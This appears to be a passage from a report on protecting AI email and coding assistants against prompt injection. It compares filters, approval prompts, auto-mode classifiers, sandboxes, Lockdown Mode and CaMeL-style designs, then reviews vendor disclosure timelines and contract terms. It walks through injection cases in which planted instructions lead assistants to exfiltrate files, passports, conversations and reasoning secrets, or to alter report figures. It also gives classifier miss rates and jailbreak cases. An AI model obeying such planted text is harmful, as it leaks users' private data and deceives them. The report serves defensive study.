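False alarms can also far outnumber the attacks a filter catches. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an attack, and a filter catches 90 per cent of attacks while flagging 1 per cent of harmless emails. It will raise about 100 false alarms for each real attack it catches, and the woman will probably learn to ignore them. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) concentrates on harmless text about security, which is especially likely to trigger false alarms. For example, an article warning about prompt injection might look like an attack because it quotes one.

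A filter may also process an email differently from the model it protects, because it is a separate program that prepares text in its own way. *Prompt Overflow* (2026) reports that four widely used filters could classify a text as harmless while the main model still carried out the unsafe request in it. A builder's filter also cannot check what the provider hides, such as encrypted reasoning or how a picture looks after the provider shrinks it.

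### Human approval

The assistant could ask the woman for approval before it sends anything. If the request showed the recipient and the attachment, she would have a good chance of noticing that her passport was about to go to a stranger.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) analyse a very similar assistant. They think approving messages is a small burden on a desktop computer, because the user has asked for the action and expects to review it. Approval is harder by voice on a phone or smartwatch. They advise against exempting messages to colleagues from approval, since an attacker could use one to ask a colleague to ignore a security alert. Even a careful user could miss data hidden in a reply using invisible characters.

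People pay less attention when they have to approve many actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

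The testers refused only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands. They refused about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They were working in a test environment and might have taken more care with their own files, but the decline during long sessions suggests that frequent requests wear people down.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. They may often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, but the figures still suggest that people think harder about a whole plan than about an individual request. An email assistant might therefore ask for approval only before it contacts a new address or sends a private file.

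### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which classifiers take over most approvals from the user. Anthropic describes two layers. The first scans web pages, files and other material for planted instructions before Claude reads it, and adds a warning if it finds something suspicious. The second checks each action before Claude takes it, and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

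Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the study (89 per cent), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 of the commands that auto mode allowed, so adding human review to it would have raised the total to 943.

In the Trajectory Labs test, none of the 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But the same models were nearly as resistant without auto mode or any other permission checks, with attacks succeeding 0.09 per cent of the time on average. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, that is two successes in 2,160. The result is good evidence that the models resisted this set of attacks, but it is weak evidence of how much auto mode adds.

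The test offers better evidence about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. With GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83 per cent when OpenAI's automatic reviewer checked its actions. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer, so the second figure may be out of date.

Auto mode did less well in tests that targeted its weaknesses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The action classifier missed 12 per cent of them at first, and 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation of an earlier version, used tasks in which the user's permission was deliberately ambiguous and found a miss rate significantly above the 17 per cent Anthropic had reported for real use, particularly because auto mode did not check some file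 edits.

Rehberger later tried three variants of an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode, five times each, and the attack worked in 60 to 80 per cent of attempts, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Rehberger says Anthropic replied that auto mode was working as designed and was a convenience, not a security guarantee.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it would still have allowed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. He wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. A builder deciding whether to trust a similar classifier should also consider what happens when it fails, since a user can usually replace a deleted draft but can't get a passport scan back from a thief.

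### A sandbox

A sandbox is an environment in which a program can reach only the files and network addresses its operator allows. Rehberger and Willison both recommend one for coding agents, with restricted network access and no passwords or keys inside. The computer enforces these limits regardless of the model's output, so they still work if an attacker finds better wording for an attack.

A sandbox around the email assistant could stop a planted instruction from installing a program on the woman's computer, but it would not necessarily protect her passport. The assistant needs her mailbox, her files and a way to send messages, so the builder has to allow access to all three from inside the sandbox, and the attacker's instruction uses nothing else.

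Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar limit for an agent that answers questions about a company's database. They say that sandboxing the code it writes doesn't make the agent less useful, but that private data can still leak through the agent's analysis and charts.

The builder can make the sandbox more effective by allowing less through it. If the assistant could open only a folder of travel documents, an attacker might still get the passport but not the woman's bank statements. If the assistant had no access to files while it summarised email from strangers, the attacker would get neither.

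### No outbound channel

The builder could also stop the assistant from sending anything, so that it only writes drafts and the woman sends them herself. The attacker's email could still make the model look for the passport, but the model could not send it.

To make this work, the builder has to block every other way private data could leave the application. It could leave in the web address of an image, as in the Google Drive attack, in a link that the woman clicks, or in an invitation that a calendar entry might send to its guests. A draft could also contain private data hidden in invisible characters, which the woman could send without knowing.

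Removing the outbound channels doesn't prevent harm inside the mailbox. An assistant that can delete or move messages could still hide an urgent email from the woman. The builder would have to remove those abilities too, or require her approval for each deletion or move.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI used this approach for Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that it announced in February 2026 and began offering to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes the restrictions as deterministic, meaning that the software applies them the same way every time, without relying on the model to judge whether a request is safe.

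OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists what changes:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images in answers | May not appear; ChatGPT does not fetch images from the web |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Users cannot give it network access |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off, though users can still upload files |
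| Memory, file uploads and sharing of conversations | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex | Unchanged |

The browsing restriction blocks the kind of route Ayush Paul exploited in Claude, because ChatGPT sends no live request that could carry private data to an attacker's server.

OpenAI says that instructions planted in a stored page or an uploaded file can still reach ChatGPT and cause a wrong answer. It also does not guarantee that data won't leak, which could still happen through routes such as connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features, and new techniques.

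On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access and changes through connected apps where these conflict with its protections. It doesn't automatically disable every app in a company's managed workspace, so administrators have to choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises them not to allow changes through an app if an attacker might be able to see the result. For example, ChatGPT could leak a secret by adding it to a document that outsiders can read.

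The setting also removes many of the features that make an agent useful. OpenAI recommends it for people and organisations with sensitive data and says most users don't need it. A user can turn it off for a single chat, so the protection depends on people leaving it on even when they most want the missing features.

Lockdown Mode and auto mode belong to particular products and do not come with the API, so a small company that makes an email assistant has to build its own versions. The company can easily leave out a tool, but it would find it much harder to match Anthropic's classifiers.

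### Designs that separate planning from reading

Other designs allow an assistant to keep some of its tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to build agents that follow it, at least in part:

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
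|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Very little through email, but the assistant cannot summarise email either |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside text | Change the content of a planned message, or sometimes its recipient |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a wrong answer about its own document |
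| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads outside text | Change the text that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and other models | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Plant instructions in any text that remains |

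The last pattern mainly protects against malicious requests from users, so it would not help the woman much. The second pattern would stop the passport theft if she had asked only for a summary, because the plan would not include searching her files or sending a message.

This safeguard would protect her less if she asked the assistant to answer the email using information from her files. The plan would then include both searching and sending, so the attacker could try to influence what the assistant looked for and what it put in the reply.

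### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, addresses this problem by tracking where each piece of data came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* how CaMeL combines the dual-LLM pattern with older methods for controlling information flow.

Suppose the woman asks, "Send my itinerary to the hotel address in my travel agent's latest email." The assistant would work as follows:

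1. A privileged model reads only her request and writes a short program. The program fetches the email, extracts the address, finds the itinerary and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. For the extraction step, the interpreter passes the email to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns only an address.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it. The itinerary has labels too.
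5. Before the message goes out, a policy written in code checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

If the email also contains an instruction to find the woman's passport, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no step for that and the quarantined model cannot search her files. The attacker could still make the quarantined model return a different address, but a policy might allow private files to go only to addresses she has typed or saved.

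That policy would also block the real hotel's address, because it came from the same email. The builder could make the assistant ask her at this point, or loosen the policy and accept more risk.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses simplified versions of these designs mathematically. With a fixed plan, an injection cannot add a tool call and can only make an answer wrong. But if the data has no labels, a wrong answer can still leak secrets. In one example, the quarantined model copied private notes into a reply, and the plan then sent that reply.

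Labels on the data do not catch every leak either. Suppose a program sends "yes" if the woman's calendar is free and "no" if it is not. Neither word is private, so a policy that checks only the words would allow both, but the recipient learns whether she is free. To prevent this, the interpreter also has to track which private facts influenced the program's choices.

CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the relevant tool call, so the program may do a lot of work before it has to stop. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the program's possible paths before it runs. If a path violates a policy, the privileged model receives an example of the violation and can rewrite the program. The extension simplifies loops to examine them, so it may reject some safe programs.

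### The cost in usefulness

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of simulated office tasks, with comparable task performance. Later tests by other researchers confirm the finding on security but not the one on task performance.

In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw itself completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies on, about half as many as the researchers' own agent. With the policies off, CaMeL performed about as well as that agent. The drop in completed tasks therefore seems to come mostly from the strict policies rather than from dividing the work between two models.

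Both teams were presenting rival designs, and differences in set-up may have affected the scores. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that CaMeL needs a description of every tool's output format in advance, because the privileged model has to write code for output it has not seen. AgentDojo's standard descriptions leave these formats out. Adding them is a modest job that a builder does once for each set of tools, but CaMeL performs poorly without them.

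Some requests are impossible under a strict separation between planning and reading untrusted data. If a user says, "Do whatever my travel agent asks in this email," the assistant can't make a plan without reading the email. *The LLMbda Calculus* includes three tasks of this kind, with the instructions in a file. Its agent could complete them only if the program explicitly marked the file's contents as trusted.

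Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to contain, because they normally decide what to do next from what they see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model instead wrote a complete plan in advance, with branches for the screens that might appear. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for AgentDojo.

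The design preserved up to 57 per cent of the performance of an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5. This figure counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the agent completed 28 per cent of the same tasks. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an agent without the protection.

Attackers could not add new actions to the plan, but they could use false information to influence which branch the agent took. Foerster and colleagues made the agent click an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice, and the extra checks they tried did not reliably prevent this. A policy based on labels is also difficult to apply, because a click can do almost anything depending on what is on the screen.

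*Kairos* (2026), a newer design, interferes much less with ordinary tasks. It lets the agent work normally but checks the effects of its actions before they leave the system. If it blocks one, it prompts the agent to continue with the rest of the user's request. On AgentDojo, it cut the success rate of attacks from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent. The agent completed 85.1 per cent of harmless tasks with the protection and 82.7 per cent without it.

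AgentDojo may understate how much defences reduce an agent's usefulness. *AgentDyn* (2026) uses more realistic tasks in which the agent has to adapt as it works. Most of the defences it compares let the agent complete more than half of AgentDojo's tasks, but all those used with GPT-4o made the agent much less useful on AgentDyn's tasks.

When there was no attack, Kairos completed almost as many AgentDyn tasks as the unprotected agent (51.7 per cent compared with 53.3 per cent). During attacks it completed far fewer (37.1 per cent compared with 55.5 per cent), and 1.7 per cent of the attacks succeeded. An unfinished reply would be a nuisance for the woman, but much less serious than a stolen passport.

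### Harms that containment leaves

Containment can prevent theft and unwanted actions because both require the application to act, and its code can block the action. It doesn't prevent a false summary, which only requires the application to display the text the user asked for.

For example, an attacker's email might make the assistant report that the travel agent has new bank details. If the woman pays the attacker, no safeguard on the assistant's tools will have failed, because she made the payment herself. As with FireTail's calendar invitations, she does not see the clues that might have made her suspicious, and she may trust her assistant more than she would trust a stranger.

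A planted instruction could also change what the assistant tells her about other emails, for example by hiding the real travel agent's warning about the fraud. The builder can make this much harder by using a separate copy of the model to summarise each email, so that a malicious message affects only its own summary. Showing the sender and the original text beside the summary would also help.

Bad advice is harder to contain. If the woman asks which of several hotels to book, the assistant has to compare information from different sources, any of which could be malicious. It might recommend the attacker's hotel without taking any forbidden action. The builder can show her the sources, but checking them all would take much of the time she hoped to save.

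Application safeguards can be enough for an assistant that files receipts or drafts routine replies, provided the builder accepts some loss of usefulness and writes code that blocks serious actions. They are not enough if people rely on the assistant for medical or financial advice, because much of the protection against a planted falsehood then has to come from the model's ability to resist it, which the builder of a hosted application cannot repair.

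## How long vendors take and what disclosure deadlines achieve

The builder of an email assistant cannot repair a hosted model, so a flaw in the model lasts until the provider deals with it. Outsiders cannot force a repair either, but they can set a date for publishing the flaw. In cases researchers have documented since 2025, publication sometimes led a vendor to reconsider a report, and a planned publication date may have hurried a partial repair. There is much less evidence that deadlines lead to complete repairs.

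### Waiting for an answer

In March 2025 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) began telling AI companies about two jailbreaks that worked, with almost the same wording, on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's service. One also worked on Meta's AI. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) says that either jailbreak could get a model to give instructions on subjects such as illegal drugs, weapons and malware. CERT/CC rates the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, but considers the risk greater because so many services shared the weakness.

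CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March, and X (for Grok) on 8 April. It published on 25 April. The first five companies had 50 days, slightly more than CERT/CC's usual 45, while X had only 17.

Seven vendors have an entry in the note, but only DeepSeek's includes a statement. The note lists Copilot as affected but has no entry for Microsoft. DeepSeek replied after three weeks. In the example it received, the model appeared to reveal its internal parameters and hidden instructions, but DeepSeek said the model had invented these, so nothing had leaked. It therefore considered the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not "an architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving the model's protection.

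The note gives DeepSeek's status for the first jailbreak as "Not Affected", even though its description lists DeepSeek among the affected services. The two entries are consistent only if a jailbreak doesn't count as a vulnerability, in which case a vendor can be listed as unaffected by a jailbreak that works on its model.

The note also says that various vendors provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, which is hard to reconcile with six entries that record no statement. Some companies may have replied privately, or CERT/CC may have seen the jailbreaks stop working. Either way, a builder who read the note could not tell which models had changed, or whether the changes reached the API as well as the chat products. The note is therefore weak evidence that the deadline led to repairs, and little help to a builder deciding whether to add a filter.

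A more harmful flaw in Grok got even less of a response. *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), by the security company Adversa AI, describes how a malicious web page could steal a user's name, approximate location, subscription type and prompts from the current conversation. The user only had to ask Grok to summarise the page, and saw no warning. Adversa AI reported the flaw to Grok's maker, xAI, on 3 June 2026, directly and through xAI's bug bounty. xAI acknowledged the report without giving details or a schedule, and did not answer further messages on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August. Adversa AI published the next day, when Grok was still leaking the data, according to Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026).

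xAI makes both the model and the chat application, so it could have limited what the application does without waiting for a general remedy for prompt injection. For example, the application could have asked users before Grok opened an address containing their data. Adversa AI, which sells software with such controls, says that containing the attack doesn't require changing the model.

xAI had dismissed similar reports before. Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quotes a researcher who spent weeks in 2024 answering the company's questions about prompt injection, only to see it close every report as "Informational". The researcher then published them to warn people.

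The company responded much faster to a report about Grok Build, its coding assistant. On the weekend of 11 July 2026, a researcher reported that the tool was sending customers' entire code repositories to online storage the company controlled. By Tuesday the company, now called SpaceXAI, had promised to delete the data, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026).

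Adversa AI's report was still private at the time, while the one about Grok Build seems to have been public from the start. That may be why the company reacted so differently, but the Grok Build flaw was also easier to deal with. It was in the tool, not the model, and a company can delete files without solving a research problem. Even after deletion, customers whose code contained passwords or access keys might still have to replace them.

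### Reports that vendors first turned down

A deadline puts little pressure on a vendor that thinks it has nothing to fix. In May 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green examined the encrypted reasoning that AI services return to applications, which the applications send back with their next request. He found that reasoning produced for one customer of OpenAI or Anthropic also worked in another customer's account, which suggested that each company used a single key to encrypt all its customers' reasoning.

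In *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (Cryptography Engineering, 29 May 2026), Green reports being unable to turn this into a serious attack. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the report, and Green's scripts reached it too late. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning for application developers to its documentation. Green took these answers as permission to publish. Green thinks Anthropic's decision is fine, except that it trusts application developers, but still urges both companies to make encrypted reasoning unusable outside the account and session it came from, because "you're better off patching holes before you see the water coming through them". Green does not mention a report to Google.

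By early July, other researchers had shown that the flaw exposed people's secrets at all three companies. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) collected 6,708 records of AI agents' work that people had posted online, and recovered the hidden reasoning in them. The hidden reasoning in 328 of the records (4.9 per cent) contained at least one sensitive item. Records from real users, rather than benchmark tests, yielded 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses.

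The people who posted these records could not have checked the encrypted parts. Some had asked an agent to remove private details before they shared a session, but the model sometimes repeated those details in its hidden reasoning while working out what to remove. Of 704 private items from real users' sessions, 64 did not appear in the visible conversation.

Panfilov and colleagues reported the flaw to the three providers, as well as to Microsoft and Hugging Face. All the providers acknowledged the report, and the team could then no longer carry out the attacks. On 11 August, Willison described the flaw as apparently fixed, so the repair came at most about six weeks after the tests and up to three months after Green's report.

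Application builders could not have made this repair. Without the encryption key, they cannot read the reasoning or remove secrets from it, and they cannot change which reasoning the provider's servers accept. Many also have to send the reasoning back to the provider so that the model can continue a task. Builders could only limit the damage by deleting the reasoning from any records they shared. A provider can keep the reasoning on its own servers, or encrypt it so that it works only for the original user and conversation. The providers' repair does not protect passwords that someone had already recovered, so the owners of exposed passwords and keys still need to replace them.

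The second report succeeded largely because it had evidence of harm that the first one lacked. Green's report described the same underlying weakness, and the companies could have investigated what it might expose, but the flaw stayed open until outsiders did so. The paper says that the providers had not acknowledged any security implications in May, but Green attributes this view only to Anthropic. OpenAI could not reproduce the result, a problem that a better demonstration can solve.

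Anthropic also changed its mind about a flaw that Rehberger reported on 25 October 2025. A planted instruction could make Claude collect a user's data, including past conversations, and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude's internet access was limited, but Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* explains that the attack got the data out through Anthropic's own Files API, which stores files that customers upload. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability. After Rehberger published his findings, Anthropic said that the flaw was within the scope of its bounty programme.

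The flaw remained after Anthropic accepted Rehberger's report. In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work, and two days later the security firm PromptArmor showed that attackers could steal Cowork users' files in the same way. PromptArmor described the original vulnerability as "acknowledged but not remediated". Anthropic then acknowledged the risk and said it was updating the virtual machine, the isolated environment where Cowork runs, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. By then almost twelve weeks had passed since Rehberger's report.

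Anthropic had launched a new product with a flaw it already knew about, as Google had with Antigravity, where invisible characters still worked. Anthropic could have prevented this theft without making the model immune to planted instructions, for instance by allowing uploads from Claude's environment only to the user's own account.

### Repairs that cover only the reported attack

Microsoft responded far more quickly to Håkon Måløy's report about Copilot for Word, but its repairs were incomplete. In Måløy's example, an employee downloads a market analysis that contains hidden instructions and uses it as a source for a financial report. Copilot changes some of the company's figures and copies the instructions into the new report. When a colleague uses that report as a source, the same thing happens, even though the colleague has never seen the market analysis.

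*Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 2026), on Måløy's blog, gives an unusually full timeline. Måløy reported the flaw on 6 March. Microsoft acknowledged the report three days later, confirmed the behaviour on 31 March and released a first change on 3 April. On 9 April Måløy verified that the original wording no longer worked, but found the same day that the attack still worked if the hidden instructions set a different task. Microsoft opened a second case.

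Måløy had given Microsoft 90 days and extended the deadline twice. One extension, at Microsoft's request, moved publication to 15 July. Microsoft's second change, which replaced the model behind Copilot with GPT-5.5, went live on 14 July. The next day, Måløy reproduced the attack with the newer GPT-5.6. Måløy published on 28 July, 144 days after the first report, while the attack still worked.

Microsoft released the second change one day before the agreed publication date, which suggests that the deadline affected its schedule. But this is only one case, and Microsoft may have been about to adopt GPT-5.5 anyway.

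Microsoft gave a more positive account of the result. In a statement TechRadar quotes, it said it had "addressed the findings reported by the researcher", but it did not say when a complete fix would arrive. The statement could be true of the exact wording Måløy first reported, but a customer who read only the statement might conclude that the problem was over. Måløy's account is better evidence of whether the problem was over, because it includes a successful attack after both changes.

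Microsoft patched another group of Copilot flaws, a chain of vulnerabilities that Rehberger reported in 2025, and assigned them CVE-2026-24299. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes the chain. One of the flaws used an HTML preview to send data out, and a programmer can change a preview so that it no longer contacts outside servers. The Word attack has no such channel to close, because the feature is meant to use text from one document to write another.

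### The dates compared

| Flaw | Reported | First known response | Repair | Published | Who was protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two jailbreaks in several services | 6 March to 8 April 2025 | DeepSeek replied on 27 March | Unspecified changes by some vendors | 25 April 2025 | Unclear |
| Copilot chain, CVE-2026-24299 | 2025 | Date unknown | Patched | 2026 | Copilot users |
| Theft through Claude's Files API | 25 October 2025 | Closed as a safety issue | Updates to Cowork under way in January 2026 | After Anthropic closed the report | Cowork users, once updated |
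| Copilot for Word | 6 March 2026 | Acknowledged on 9 March | Partial, on 3 April and 14 July | 28 July 2026 | Word users, against the original wording |
| Encrypted reasoning | May 2026, and again that summer | Turned down, later acknowledged | By 11 August 2026 | 29 May 2026; full attack by 11 August | Everyone using the three providers' APIs |
| Data theft in Grok | 3 June 2026 | Acknowledged, date unknown | None by 20 August | 20 August 2026 | Nobody |
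| Uploads by Grok Build | 11–12 July 2026 | By 14 July | Promise to delete the data | Apparently at once | Customers, in part |

We can't infer from these cases how long vendors usually take, because researchers choose what to write up, and a company that ignores a serious report makes a better story than one that fixes a flaw within a week. Suppose a provider receives 100 reports, fixes 80 of the flaws within a month and leaves 20 open for more than six months. If researchers write about a tenth of the quick fixes and half of the flaws left open, the public will hear about eight quick cases and ten slow ones. The provider will seem slow in more than half of cases, although it was slow in only a fifth.

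Other gaps in the record make vendors look better than they are. A researcher who has signed a non-disclosure agreement cannot complain in public about a flaw the vendor hasn't fixed. Reports still under embargo are missing too, and these will include some of the slowest cases. The record also depends heavily on a few people. Rehberger found two of the seven flaws in the table and several of the flaws involving invisible characters, so the record partly reflects which products Rehberger chooses to test.

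Some improvements happen without a report. Adversa AI found that a jailbreak related to its Grok attack worked on Gemini, but did not tell Google because Google's programme excludes jailbreaks. By August the jailbreak worked much less often. Adversa AI could not tell whether Google had changed its filters, its model or both.

A provider could correct much of this by publishing the dates of every report it receives, including those it rejects. Until then, the cases are better evidence of how responses go wrong than of how often responses go wrong.

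### What publication achieves without a complete fix

When a vendor has patched a flaw in ordinary software, customers can learn from the published report what to install. If there is no complete fix, the main reasons to publish are to pressure the vendor and to warn people who might be able to protect themselves.

Måløy argues that the warning is justified because organisations cannot reduce a risk they have never heard of. The blog post advises Copilot users to distrust documents from outside, check them before using them as sources, and review Copilot's work before sharing it. A careful reader might notice a changed figure but could easily miss hidden text. According to the post, nothing customers can do fully solves the problem.

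Application builders can do more because they control the tools. Adversa AI suggests separating the reading of strangers' text from the tools, asking for approval, and setting an alarm for suspicious sequences of events, such as an agent reading outside text, running code and then contacting an unfamiliar server. This advice would help the maker of an email assistant even if xAI never repaired Grok. The CERT/CC note on the two jailbreaks has no advice for builders, and its "Solution" section mentions only the vendors' changes.

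The evidence on whether public disclosure pushes vendors to act is mixed. Anthropic accepted the Files API report only after publication, and Microsoft changed Copilot's model the day before Måløy was due to publish. But even after publication, Anthropic released Cowork with the same weakness, and Google announced no general fix for invisible characters. A company can respond to bad publicity by answering a researcher or reclassifying a report, neither of which protects customers. It is less likely to rebuild part of a product or solve an open research problem to meet someone else's deadline.

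### What publication tells attackers

The main objection to a disclosure deadline is that publication can give attackers a method before anyone has a defence. Måløy and Adversa AI tried to avoid this by describing what their attacks do while withholding the exact text that makes them work. This should stop people who would copy an attack, but a skilled attacker may need only the general idea.

The encrypted-reasoning flaw shows that others can turn an incomplete result into a working attack. Green published a weakness that had no serious use at the time. About five weeks later, Panfilov and colleagues had built on that work to recover secrets at all three providers. They reported their attack privately, but a criminal who developed the same attack from Green's post would not have reported it.

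However, keeping Green's discovery secret might not have protected people for long. Green found the weakness in about twenty hours over a weekend, with AI coding agents running the experiments, so someone else could have found it just as easily. The post also led to the research that finally persuaded the providers to act. Publication probably did more good than harm, although we might not know if someone had used the flaw to steal passwords during those weeks.

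Suppose the harm from a flaw is proportional to the number of attackers who can use it, the number of unprotected applications and the time until the repair. Publishing the flaw multiplies the number of attackers by *m*, leaves a share *e* of those applications unprotected, and multiplies the time until the repair by *t*. It reduces the total harm if *m* × *e* × *t* is less than 1.

If publication triples the number of attackers, leads a fifth of builders to add a safeguard and halves the time to a repair, harm rises by 20 per cent (3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.2). If the researcher withholds enough detail that the number of attackers only doubles, harm falls by 20 per cent (2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8). If the vendor has no repair to speed up, *t* stays at 1, and when attackers double, harm falls only if more than half of the builders add a safeguard.

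Nobody has measured these quantities for the flaws described here, and attackers and applications vary, but the calculation still helps to distinguish the cases. With the encrypted reasoning, builders could do little but the providers could fix the flaw quickly, so most of the benefit of publication came from pressure on the providers. Microsoft had no complete fix for Word after 144 days, so publication there had to be justified mainly by what customers could do with the warning. Publishing such a flaw without usable advice gives up most of that benefit.

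### What a deadline should require

A short deadline can end testing too early. From 2028, Project Zero plans to allow only 30 days. If Måløy had used that period, publication would have fallen on 5 April, two days after Microsoft's first change and four days before Måløy found that the change was incomplete. Readers might have wrongly concluded that Microsoft had fixed the flaw. CERT/CC's usual 45 days would have ended on 20 April, by which time Måløy knew the attack still worked. For flaws in model behaviour, researchers therefore need time after each attempted repair to try new versions of the attack.

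An embargo that lasts until the vendor has a complete fix would be worse. A complete fix for prompt injection may never exist, so a vendor could always ask for another extension, and customers would never be warned.

It makes more sense to set dates for things a vendor can certainly deliver. Within a few weeks, the vendor can say whether it accepts the report and, if not, why. By the publication date, it can release whatever partial protection it has and tell builders how often the attack still succeeds and what they should change. The researcher can then publish a description of the flaw without the exact attack. An extension is reasonable if the vendor names a specific change and a release date, but not just because the problem is difficult.

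Under these rules, xAI would have missed the first date long before Adversa AI published. Microsoft would have met the early dates, but saying it had addressed the findings would not have been enough, because it did not tell customers that the attack still worked.

If a vendor rejects a report, the researcher has little reason to delay publishing. But as Green found, a flaw that both the researcher and the vendor consider minor can turn out to be serious. The researcher could first ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for a second opinion, especially if the same flaw might affect a company that has not heard about it. Green's post names two providers, and Google also had the flaw.

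When a provider discovers a flaw itself, no outside researcher sets a deadline for warning users. According to Willison, Anthropic paid Ayush Paul no bounty for reporting the leak through Claude's web tool because the company said it had already found the flaw itself. Until the repair, Anthropic's users were exposed to a flaw the company says it knew about.

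## What contracts and laws require of each party

A provider that knows about a flaw in its model usually has no contractual duty to tell the builders who use it. Under the standard terms of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the builder bears most of the risk. New laws, mainly in the European Union, shift some of that risk to the provider. But lawmakers wrote them with installed software, personal data or catastrophes in mind, and it is often unclear how they apply to a hosted model that follows instructions in a stranger's email.

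### What the providers promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide the API "as is", with no warranty that it is free of errors. Google (2021) uses the same phrase in its general API terms, which also apply to Gemini. In its services agreement of May 2025, OpenAI went slightly further by promising that its services would match their documentation in all material respects, but it did not guarantee "that defects will be corrected".

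OpenAI's promise helps a builder only if the flaw contradicts the documentation. If the documentation warns that a model may follow instructions planted in an email, a model that does so is working as described, so the warning protects OpenAI as well as helping the builder.

OpenAI's agreement has a newer version, dated 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such terms, quotes the same exclusion of indirect losses from the new version, and its automated summary lists the same limit on damages. OpenAI's main protections therefore seem to remain.

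| | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) | OpenAI (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty on performance | None | None | The service matches its documentation |
| Most the provider pays | 12 months' fees | 6 months' fees | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Lawsuits the provider covers for the builder | Intellectual property | None | Intellectual property |
| Lawsuits the builder covers for the provider | Those about the builder's inputs or breaches of the usage rules | Those about misuse, breaches of the terms or any data sent to the API | Those about the builder's application, its content or breaches of the agreement |
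| Promise to warn of flaws in the model | None | None | None |

Anthropic and OpenAI offer builders an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's lawsuits. They would defend a builder if, for example, a novelist claimed that the model's output copied a book. Google Cloud offers a similar indemnity for generally available Gemini models that customers buy through its Vertex AI platform, so a builder's protection can depend on which Google service it uses to reach the same model. None of these indemnities would pay for a leaked mailbox. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also withdraw its indemnity if the builder switched off a relevant safety feature.

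The builder's indemnity is much broader. OpenAI's terms require the builder to cover claims "related to" the builder's application, which would clearly include a lawsuit over an email assistant. Anthropic's terms require the builder to cover claims concerning the builder's inputs, which would probably include the same lawsuit, except to the extent that it arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law. The limits on damages do not apply to these payments, so a builder could owe the provider far more than the provider could owe the builder for the same flaw.

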